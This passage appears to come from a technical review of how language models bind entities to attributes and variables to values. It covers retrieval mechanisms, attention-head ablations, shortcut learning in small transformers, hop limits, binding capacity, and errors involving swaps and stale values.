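As an example with invented values, let $w_{\text{pos}} = 5$, $\sigma = 1$, $w_{\text{lex}} = 2$ and $w_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$ everywhere. After the intervention, ale has a probability of 64%, jam 19%, pie 14% and tea 3%. Without the intervention, all three mechanisms point to group 4, and tea has a probability of 94%.

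To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and averaged the model's output probabilities for each combination. The table gives the similarity between the formula's predictions and the measured averages for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, where 1 means identical. Each group contains three items, and the columns show which one the question asks for.

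| Version of the formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

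The full formula averages 0.95. Exact position averages 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. Position is more useful than this comparison suggests, because the exact version puts all its probability on one group and so does badly whenever the model picks a neighboring group. Blurred position alone does much better, and dropping the positional term from the full formula lowers the score in every column. The table also shows that the reflexive mechanism matters most when the answer comes first in its group and hardly at all when it comes last, which confirms the reason for having it.

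The sum fits well, but it is a simplification because it leaves out interactions between the mechanisms. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical signal becomes stronger and the positional one weaker. A nearby reflexive signal suppresses the lexical one.

Filler text also changes the mixture of mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups in Gemma-2-2B's lists of boxes. Making the text ten times as long had little effect. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model relied slightly more on position even though the positional signal became blurrier. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why models often miss information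 in the middle of long texts.

### Different models, different mixtures

The positional and lexical signals also appear separately inside individual attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* examined heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B that find the right box in a list of nine. In these heads, order usually takes up two or three dimensions, and word identity takes up nine or ten. Swapping either kind of information between two boxes moved some of the attention from one to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the attention score remained unexplained, so these heads may also use other information.

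How much a model relies on each mechanism depends partly on its design. In the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, every layer uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Many newer models are hybrids that treat position differently in different layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the interventions on 22 models. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 standard RoPE models, but in none of the nine hybrids. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, 65% were positional in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B. Many answers matched none of the three, including 43% of those from Qwen3-1.7B.

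These models differ in many ways besides position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained on the same data. In one hybrid, half the layers use RoPE and attend only to nearby text, while the other half attend to all the text and have no position encoding. The standard model gave about three lexical or reflexive answers for every positional one, and the hybrid gave about seven. A probe recovered an item's place in the list with 82.7% accuracy from the hybrid and 94.8% from the standard model, but it recovered the paired object equally well from both.

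The hybrid scored higher than the standard model on a general benchmark for long texts, 58.3 against 47.1, but was worse at telling similar items apart. In one test, each text contained four numbers, each paired with a different four-word key, and the model had to return the number for one key. When the keys had no words in common, the standard model got 97.0% right and the hybrid 88.2%. When they shared two words, the scores were 84.6% and 57.4%. In the longer version of the test, most of each model's errors were numbers that belonged to another key, which is a binding error. A single average for long texts would hide this weakness. The result also fits Dhayalkar's prediction that similar keys cause confusion, although he meant the key vectors inside attention heads, which this experiment did not measure.

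*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) gives a reason for models to rely less on position. Heads that attend to particular symbols tolerate longer sequences than heads that attend to particular locations, though neither strategy is better for every task.

Li and Webb concluded that training data, not architecture, determines whether symbolic mechanisms emerge. They removed several features of attention from small transformers, including the separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and their test for an abstract variable still succeeded in about 90–100% of cases. This may be consistent with Enouen and Galhotra's findings about which of several mechanisms a model relies on most, because architecture could matter a lot for that even if it matters little for whether a mechanism appears at all.

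### Heads that only look like binding heads

Researchers often look for the parts of a model that perform a task by finding attention heads that attend to the right words. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this method on three models that each use about one billion parameters per token. The prompts name two people and their cities, then repeat one name followed by "lives in". In each model, Xu selected the five heads whose attention best matched a binding head and disabled them by replacing each head's output with its average. Xu did the same with previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and with random heads from the same layers as the first five.

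| Model | Accuracy before | Five apparent binding heads disabled | Previous-token heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37 points | −6 points | −8 points |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −27 points | −32 points | +6 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91% | −9 points | −38 points | about −6 points |

In Pythia, the apparent binding heads were making the model worse at binding. They gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, and four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text, whatever it was. With these heads active, Pythia ranked the right city above the wrong one in 73% of cases. With them disabled, it gave the right city as its top answer in 86%, so some of the improvement must have come from choosing correctly between the two cities, and not just from no longer answering with words that weren't cities.

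Excluding heads that mainly attend to the first token solved the problem in Pythia, where disabling the next five candidates lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same rule failed in OLMo because it excluded the heads that contributed to accuracy, and disabling their replacements changed accuracy by less than one point. Xu therefore recommends disabling heads one at a time. In OLMo, three of the original five heads raised accuracy, one lowered it and one had almost no effect.

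Xu tested three other tasks, and emphasizes that no two of the twelve model-task combinations matched in both their most important group of heads and the size of its effect. This is a weak standard for difference, because two effects will rarely be exactly equal. On binding, both OLMo and OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads, though the comparison between groups is rough because the groups differed in size. OLMoE, for example, had eight previous-token heads and five apparent binding heads. The Pythia results are much clearer evidence that a head's attention pattern can be misleading about its function.

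### Two characters on one token

The retrieval mechanisms retrieve one fact at a time, but some questions require comparing two. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether a single token can hold facts about two characters. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a four-sentence description that hinted at one of 15 traits, such as bravery. At the end of every sentence, they used a probe to predict the trait of each character mentioned so far.

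An ordinary linear probe gives the same answer at a given token whichever character the researchers have in mind. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several classifiers, which they call slots, together with a router for each character that decides how much weight each classifier gets:

$$\mathbf{p}_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\,\mathbf{z}_{k,t}\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_{e,t}$ gives the predicted probabilities of character $e$'s possible traits at token $t$, $\mathbf{z}_{k,t}$ contains classifier $k$'s scores for the 15 traits, and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the weight from the router. Accuracy was 29.7% with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, while guessing would give about 7%.

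One classifier learned to read the trait of the character currently being described and another learned to read that of the previous character, although Bogdan and Lindsey had not assigned them these roles. They call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream represent "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave", and one token can hold both kinds of information.

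Consider a list that contains "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Bob's tokens carry a copy of the information about Alice. To find out whether the model uses this copy, Bogdan and Lindsey changed the activations at Bob's tokens and asked four kinds of question:

- "Who came after Alice?" Activations from a list in another order shifted the answer toward a different character. The model therefore uses the copy to follow the order of the list.
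- "Do any traits conflict?" Adding a vector that made the previous character's trait the opposite of Bob's made the model more likely to report a conflict.
- Is anybody tall? Activations from a list with a tall Alice had almost no effect at Bob's tokens, although they made the model say yes when the researchers inserted them at Alice's own tokens.
- What is the tall character's name? Again, only changes to a character's own tokens affected the answer.

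The copy thus helps the model compare neighbors, but the model doesn't use it to recall facts about Alice, even though a probe can read her trait from the copy. In the last test, though, Alice's own tokens still contained the original information, and the model might use the copy if the original were missing.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found that models reread a binding from its source when a question requires it, instead of keeping it in a lasting slot. A probe at one object's token decoded that object's colors only slightly better than another object's, and the advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

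### Available information and wrong answers

The unused copy did no harm in these experiments, because the model could find the same information elsewhere. The gap between available and used information matters more when the answer is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 74% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing. A possible reason is that the model locates the right item even when it errs, but competing items interfere with reading it out. The evidence in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) favors this explanation, based on a memory task in which the model has to recall items from a few steps earlier.

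The clearest case of unused information comes from a much simpler setting, the small models that process nested brackets in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026). Probes could read the brackets' nesting depth, the distance between them in the nested structure, and which open bracket came last. Removing the directions that encoded depth or distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it.

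Such findings can overstate what a model "knows" when it answers wrongly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared probes on the hidden state with decoders that saw only the model's output scores for the candidate answers. On held-out errors from late in training, the comparison did not show that the hidden state contained more information than the scores. A probe can therefore be right where the model is wrong simply because it makes better use of information that is also in the output scores.

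### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

If a model can't recall facts from the prior-entity slot, it should struggle with a sentence that attaches two facts to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with a single word, in this case "drinks". Each pair of sentences contains four facts but only two object words, so the model has to link each object word to two people with different roles.

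Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models at the time, succeeded most consistently. Even a score of 75% would be weak evidence of success, because a model could reach it by storing one of the two facts on each object word and guessing the other.

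Models did better on two sets of control sentences. Most were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Models also did substantially better on sentences like "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob".

The controls support the idea that two bindings on one word are difficult, but they don't quite prove it. "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is also an unusual construction, so a model could fail to parse it even if it could store both bindings. It is also unclear how the successful models store them. They might combine each person and verb into a single vector, keep the two facts in separate slots, or spread them over neighboring tokens such as the period. The test also required an immediate answer, but a model that writes out its reasoning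 can avoid the difficulty by first restating the facts as separate sentences.

### Does a mixture count as systematic binding?

The case for saying yes starts with the mixture formula, which has no term for any particular name or food, so replacing Tim with Rosa or tea with rice doesn't change the scores. Lookup by place, by word or by pointer can work for any familiar filler, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's rules apply to anything of the right form. The trouble in the middle of long lists could be a memory limit, which Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to excuse, and people also remember the beginning and end of a list best.

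However, the formula can't show that a model treats all names alike. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted it to averages over many names and objects, so the similarity could be 0.95 even if the model bound some words better than others and the differences averaged out. Enouen and Galhotra's test with similar keys shows that the choice of words can matter a great deal, at least in small models.

One objection is that the same facts can become harder to retrieve when only their order changes. "Tim loves tea" means the same at the end of a list as in the middle, but a mixture of mechanisms that depends on position treats them differently. A model could also, in principle, answer "What does Tim love?" but fail on "Who loves tea?", because the first question can use the lexical mechanism while the second needs the reflexive one. In a Classical system, both answers would come from the same structured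 representation. Memory limits don't easily explain the errors on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" either, since there are only four facts and most models recall them almost perfectly from simpler sentences.

The evidence suggests that the models in these studies handle new fillers fairly systematically, but order and sentence structure less so. When the three mechanisms agree, the models' answers are more reliable than any one mechanism would make them. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists in which each name and object appeared only once. If Ann loves both ale and pie, looking up "Ann" leads to two groups, and the formula doesn't specify which one the model will choose. The same problem arises in a payment list where two invoices share an account.

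## Does training replace shortcuts with a general procedure?

Training can add a general procedure and still leave a shortcut in use. Wu and colleagues found this in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on a single binding task and examined at many points during training. The model learned the shortcut first and the general procedure much later, and it used the general procedure only for the cases that the shortcut got wrong.

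### A program traced by hand

The model reads a short program and has to give the value of one variable. The real programs have 17 lines, but a shorter one works the same way:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of c. Line 5 sets c to b, line 2 sets b to a, and line 1 sets a to 1, so the answer is 1, reached through three assignments, or hops. The other three assignments form a distractor chain, which leads from f through e and d to 2. If the query were for f, the answer would be 2, and a model that always gave the number on line 1 would be wrong.

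The full programs have 16 assignments and a query, and the queried chain has one to four hops. Some distractor chains are separate from it and others branch off it. In early experiments with simpler programs, models relied on surface features, such as which chain was longest. Wu and colleagues therefore made their generator more likely to extend chains that were already long, so that a program usually contains several long ones. They trained the 12-layer transformer, which has 37.8 million parameters, on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

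### Three phases

| Training steps | Test accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | rising to over 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

In the second phase, the model got over 90% of programs right if the answer was on line 1 and about 65% if it was on line 2. The line-1 shortcut worked so well because the generator always puts a number on line 1, where there is no earlier variable to copy, and a chain that starts early has more chances to grow. Favoring long chains was meant to block one shortcut, but it probably made this one more useful. Training runs from five other random starting points went through the same three phases.

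### How a value moves along the chain

Wu and colleagues traced the general procedure with interchange interventions in which the second program differed only in the number at the start of the queried chain. They found that the value moved from line to line along the chain. In the short program above, for a query about f, the value would move from the "2" on line 3 to the "d" on line 4, then to the "e" on line 6, and finally to the query.

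A few attention heads perform most of this computation. One in layer 6 handles most of the first hop, with some contribution from layer 7. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 handle the second and third hops, and three in layer 11 copy the result to the final colon, where the model gives its answer. The head in layer 8 contributes to both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model represents bindings similarly at different points in the chain.

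Names and numbers occupy separate parts of the residual stream. The researchers found 10 directions that best predicted the number and 26 that best predicted the variable's name, then swapped only those parts between programs. The swaps had the intended effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. The model had thus learned to use the residual stream much like a computer's memory. A second model did about as well as the first, even though its training data left out 10% of the pairings of variables and numbers. The training data still included every letter and digit, so this did not test Marcus's argument about unseen items.

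Wu and colleagues used linear probes to try to read the values of all the variables from the end of each line, but even in the best layer the probes got only 31% of the assigned variables right. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But the query comes last, so the model can't pick out those bindings while it processes the assignments. A better explanation for the low accuracy may be that the model keeps each value on its own line and never collects them in one place.

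### The shortcut that stayed

When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has more than one hop, the fully trained model mostly copies the number straight to the final colon in layer 1 instead of carrying it along the chain. Replacing the activations there changed the answer in over 80% of cases, both in the second phase and at the end of training. However, the model stopped using the line-2 shortcut.

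Layer 1 is too early for the model to have followed a chain of several hops, so that layer presumably copies the number from line 1 in every program. Later layers would then replace it when the chain leads to a different number. If so, the model is following a rule that uses the number on line 1 as the default. For programs like those in training, that rule is just as accurate as tracing every chain.

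Test accuracy could not have revealed the shortcut, because the default is right whenever the model relies on it. A score above 99.9% means fewer than 49 errors on the 49,000 test programs. Sorting the results by number of hops or by the line with the answer didn't reveal the shortcut either, and testing a million more programs from the same generator would not have helped.

Wu and colleagues revealed the shortcut by testing the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. If the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high at all lengths, but if it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. This is probably because the number on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the final colon in training, so the model could learn to find it by its approximate distance. In a program with 20 assignments, the same distance leads to line 5.

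The general procedure could in principle have handled these programs, but it didn't override the shortcut, perhaps because the shortcut already got such cases right in training and left few errors to learn from. The failures are also unexpected, since someone worried about generalization would probably test long chains with late answers, where this model does well.

### Addition first, assignment second

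A model does not always learn a shortcut first. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as `c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19`, where the answer is 36. Each problem adds two numbers, two variables or one of each, and sums wrap around at 59, as hours do at 12.

The trained model solves these problems in three steps:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, and the final equals sign picks up the two items to be added.
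2. In layer 2, the equals sign matches the variable names and fetches the numbers that carry them.
3. The MLP adds the two numbers.

The vector that enters the MLP is nearly the same for 3 + 4 as for b + c when b = 3 and c = 4. When the researchers ran the addition part alone on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94% right. The model therefore has one procedure for addition and two ways of supplying the numbers. It learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps and learned assignment quite suddenly around step 5,300.

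Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the possible number pairs from the training data, in every form, and kept certain variables off one side of the plus sign. The final model correctly solved 99.4% of the problems with the removed pairs and 99.6% of those with a variable on an unfamiliar side. The second result meets Hadley's standard of strong systematicity, because the model handled variables in positions they never occupied in training.

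But the model reached that standard late. Until about step 14,500, it failed completely when b was on the right, one of the positions missing from training, although it did well on the kinds of problem that training covered. No training example directly rewarded closing this gap. In another run, the gap affected k on the left instead, so the developers could not have known in advance which variable to check. If they had stopped at step 10,000, the model would have scored very well but still been unreliable on one variable.

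In both experiments, later learning built on what the model had already learned. Exoo and colleagues' model had an addition procedure that worked for any two numbers, while Wu and colleagues' model had a rule that worked only for some programs. Wu and colleagues' model may also have had more opportunity to take a shortcut, since the answer always appeared somewhere in the program.

### Why binding comes late

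Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a theory of why models learn such dependencies late and suddenly. Common local patterns, such as a semicolon at the end of a line, dominate the early training signal, and attention heads settle on them. The softmax then makes it hard for a head to change. If $s$ is the score that a head gives to the token that matters, and $A$ is the resulting attention weight, the training signal for that score is

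$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $k$ runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. The factor $A$ in front is the problem. If the head gives a semicolon a score 10 points higher, $A$ is only about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, so the head gets almost no signal to attend to the right token. Once its attention to the semicolon weakens, $A$ grows, the signal grows with it, and learning speeds up. Written steps help, on this account, because each step has a training signal of its own that doesn't have to pass back through the whole chain.

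Zhao and Du tested the theory on small transformers that learned simple code. Blocking the training signal from punctuation and keywords made the models learn binding sooner, and adding noise to the signal from variables delayed it. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with an extra reward for attending from a variable's use to its definition. Its accuracy at filling in missing variable names in Python rose from 33.5% to 36.2%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result is only weak evidence for the theory, since almost any theory would predict some benefit from training attention heads to attend to the right token.

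Zhao and Du's theory fits the order of events in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but not the details. In the experiment, the general procedure mainly competed with a rule about where to find the answer, not with punctuation. The theory explains why a general procedure is slow to appear, but not why a shortcut would survive afterward.

### How many hops fit into the layers?

Wu and colleagues also tested chains longer than four hops, up to 13, and accuracy stayed high as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. But if these programs also had 16 assignments, the longest chains are easier than they sound, because a chain of 13 leaves only three other lines and the last number in the program is usually the answer. Nothing in training favored answering with the last number, so the general procedure is still the likelier explanation. However, the model has only 12 layers, so it can't have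 made 13 hops at a rate of one per layer.

A transformer that answers without writing out steps must trace the chain within its layers. If each layer made one hop, the longest chain it could trace would be about as long as the model is deep. But attention works on all lines at once, so each layer can double the number of hops covered. Suppose the model has already stored, at each line, the variable two hops up that line's chain. In the next layer, each line can get information from that variable's line, which holds the variable two hops further up, making four hops in total. The layer after that reaches eight.

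Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that on a similar lookup task, $k$ hops need no more than

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. For 13 hops that is 5 layers. The small transformers they trained came close to this, with four layers enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, put the limit for $L$ attention layers between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ hops, depending on the order of the lines. With 12 layers that is at least 2,047, though the calculation assumes that the residual stream has room for everything the model collects.

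These limits apply when the prompt contains the whole chain. If the facts are in its weights instead, the model has to find the first answer before it can look up the second. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops. The amount of training data needed grew much faster. In the larger of their two datasets, three-hop questions needed 10 times as many training questions as two-hop ones, and four-hop questions needed 100 times as many.

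### From small models to pretrained ones

Pretrained models fall far short of these limits. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave 13 of them programs much like those above, with three chains each, and required an immediate answer. The longest chains the models could follow with at least 80% accuracy were only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. OLMo-3-32B has 64 layers and OLMo-3-7B has 32, but both managed about 2.6 lines. Wu and colleagues' model therefore handles longer chains than models hundreds of times its size, though those models also had to learn everything else in their training data.

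The larger models may already have the procedure. Jin and colleagues added a small trainable adjustment at a single layer of Qwen3-8B without changing the original weights. On programs with two chains of 24 lines, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%. The adjustment acts on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must move information between tokens. Without the adjustment, information about which chain a line belongs to travels only as far as the fourth line. With it, that information keeps going, and each line also receives information from further and further up its chain. When the researchers stopped lines from attending to the line that defines their variable, accuracy fell to chance.

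Small models are thus good evidence of what training can produce. They show that a transformer can learn to follow chains without a built-in binding operation, and that it can keep using a shortcut even when its score is nearly perfect. But we can't tell from them how common either outcome is in a large model, which sees far more varied text and may learn another solution, as Li and Webb's networks did. Even if a small model learns a general procedure, a large one won't necessarily use its own version by default.

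Some larger models are better at reasoning without written steps. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of four-hop questions. Models did much worse when they had to recall the facts from memory. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 60% on two hops and 34% on three, and every model was at or near chance on four. More training may not fix this quickly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters reached only about 50% on a simple two-hop question about birth years after training on a trillion tokens.

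## When do models lose track of bindings?

A model that binds a few pairs correctly may still fail when a text contains many pairs, changes them or describes very similar things. An agent can also match a request to the wrong person or file. Researchers have traced the mechanisms behind these errors only in open models, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of frontier models such as GPT and Claude. Frontier models no longer make some of the errors that smaller ones do, so results from smaller models may not apply to them.

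### Too many bindings

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how recall falls as the binding load rises. Each prompt lists $K$ entities, each with a one-word task, and then asks for the task of one of them. The model is right if it ranks that word above the 24 other possible tasks, so guessing gives 4%. To compare models, they rescale recall so that 1 is the model's own score with a single binding and 0 is guessing:

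$$r(K) = \frac{p(K) - b}{p(1) - b}$$

Here $p(K)$ is recall with $K$ bindings and $b$ is the guessing rate. The half-way load, $K_{50}$, is the number of bindings at which a smooth curve fitted to $r(K)$ falls to one half. A model that recalls a single binding 96% of the time is right only 50% of the time at its half-way load.

In 11 open models with at most 3 billion parameters, the half-way load followed

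$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is a constant. On this fit, a model with twice as many parameters has a half-way load about 77% higher. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so the load might also grow in direct proportion to size.

A broader comparison of 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters used a cruder measure, the smallest tested load at which recall fell below the half-way point. The median threshold was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for models with newer recipes. Larger models did not have higher thresholds in every family. The threshold stayed between 3 and 6 in the older Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 to 24 as model size increased, then fell to 16 in the largest model. A training recipe includes data, architecture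 and much else, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that a threshold can make a smooth decline look like a sudden collapse. Three models reached the highest load tested, 24, so their true thresholds may be higher. Among the models with at most 3 billion parameters, the difference between recipes disappeared after the researchers controlled for model size, but only three of those models were new.

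The power law was found after looking at the data, and it breaks down outside the measured range. For a model with 5 million parameters, it predicts a half-way load of 0.14 bindings, which is impossible because $r(1) = 1$ by definition. A transformer of that size trained directly on the task handled about 3.7 bindings by a different measure. The exponent might also change if the criterion were 95% recall instead of the half-way point.

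Many tasks need several bindings at once. If a model recalls each of $m$ bindings with probability $p$, the probability that it gets all of them right lies between

$$\max\{0,\ 1 - m(1-p)\} \quad \text{and} \quad p$$

If a model recalls each of ten bindings 95% of the time, it recalls all ten correctly in 50% to 95% of prompts, depending on how much the errors overlap, and in about 60% if the errors are independent. A test that asks about one random binding per prompt can't distinguish these cases.

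Adding 256 tokens of unrelated text before the question lowered recall of even a single binding by a median of 14 percentage points, and by 54 points in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The half-way load roughly halved when measured against the single-binding score without filler, but barely changed when measured against the lower score with filler. The filler may therefore make every binding harder to retrieve without reducing how many the model can hold.

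A pair's position in the list predicted errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.59–0.84 across seven models. Adding the overlap between the entities' vectors raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. The effect of position fits the weak positional retrieval that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in long lists, although here the earliest pairs were the easiest and the latest had no advantage. The small gain from overlap is mild evidence against the idea that similar vectors cause most confusions, but the researchers measured overlap at the entities and not in the attention keys, where Dhayalkar expects it to matter.

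Frontier models have largely solved plain recall. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash get nearly full marks on recall tests with 512,000 tokens of text. Small models also do better on ordinary stories than their results on lists of arbitrary pairs might suggest. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models with under a billion parameters can track entities in natural narratives, and larger ones do so more accurately than people, who make more mistakes as the situation becomes more complex.

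### Removing and swapping

A reader following objects as they move between boxes might keep a running record of each box's contents. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in open models. Their texts describe seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

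The researchers trained one set of linear probes at the last word of that phrase in CodeLlama-13B to predict which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Other probes only had to predict whether an object was in the box in question, and they were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore seems to work out the contents of one box when the question arrives. Linear probes could miss a record of all the boxes if it were stored in a more complicated form or spread over many tokens. But if the model applied the operations one after another, the box's earlier contents should also show up in earlier layers, and they didn't.

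Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found something similar for swaps. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then swaps the items of Box R and Box S. The four Gemma and Llama models in the study, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, seem to leave the original pairs unchanged when they read about the swap. When asked what Box R now contains, they redirect Box R's tag to that of Box S and then fetch "sock" from its original sentence.

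Interchange interventions support this account. Replacing activations at the end of the swap sentence had a small effect, and only for the box that sentence referred to. Replacing them at the final colon, where the model answers, had a stronger effect for all three boxes. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

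Oh and Demberg also changed the tags inside the heads that direct the model's attention. Changing the tag in the query moved a head's main attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, and changing it in the keys did so in 31%. Changing both did so in only 12%, because the two tags matched again, as in Feng and Steinhardt's double swap. In the Llama models the two changes didn't cancel out, so these models must match boxes with objects somewhat differently.

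Every text in the main experiments had only one swap. If a model doesn't update any bindings until it reaches the question, a long series of swaps becomes a long chain of redirections, which the model must either follow within the remaining layers or write out.

Removing an object caused a different problem. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks a removed object with a tag that makes the model less likely to name it. Erasing the tag at the object's own token brought the object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number did not. The tag therefore means "the jar is gone" and not "the jar is gone from Box 2". This works in the original benchmark, where each object occurs in only one box. The researchers predicted three situations in which it would fail, and tested each with 300 texts:

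| Situation | Question | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is the weakest, since a reader might take "Box 0" for a typo. The pill example has no such ambiguity, and the larger model still got it wrong about a quarter of the time. All three situations are recombined problems.

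### Old values

Replacing a value is simpler than swapping two, but the old value stays in the text. A model can then answer with an old value of the right variable, an error that *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls stale binding. In the paper's basic test, a text repeatedly assigns new values to one variable, with unrelated lines in between. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without reassignments, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values rose, even when the texts were equally long. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the variable.

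Larger models tolerate more reassignments. OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models with about 70 billion parameters still made mistakes with 64 old values. With 256, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even though it could reason briefly before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right.

In Qwen, wrong answers went together with more attention to old values. Guo and colleagues compute the share

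$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

where each $A$ is the total attention from the answer position to the old or current values. The share was 19 percentage points higher when the model was wrong. A probe could usually still read the current value in such cases, so the model had not lost it.

Many old values may together outweigh the current one. Suppose the current value has an attention score 2 points higher than each old value. It gets 88% of the attention against one old value, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$, but only 10% against 64. Each of those 64 gets just 1.4%, though, so a model that always gave its most probable answer would still be right unless the same old value occurred many times. Without such repetition, the model would fail only if some old value scored higher than the current one, which can happen because the effect of position on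 attention scores doesn't always favor the latest mention.

Position matters in practice. When a dialogue mentioned an old preference again and plainly described it as out of date, moving that mention closer to the question raised how often Qwen answered with the old preference from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference in either arrangement.

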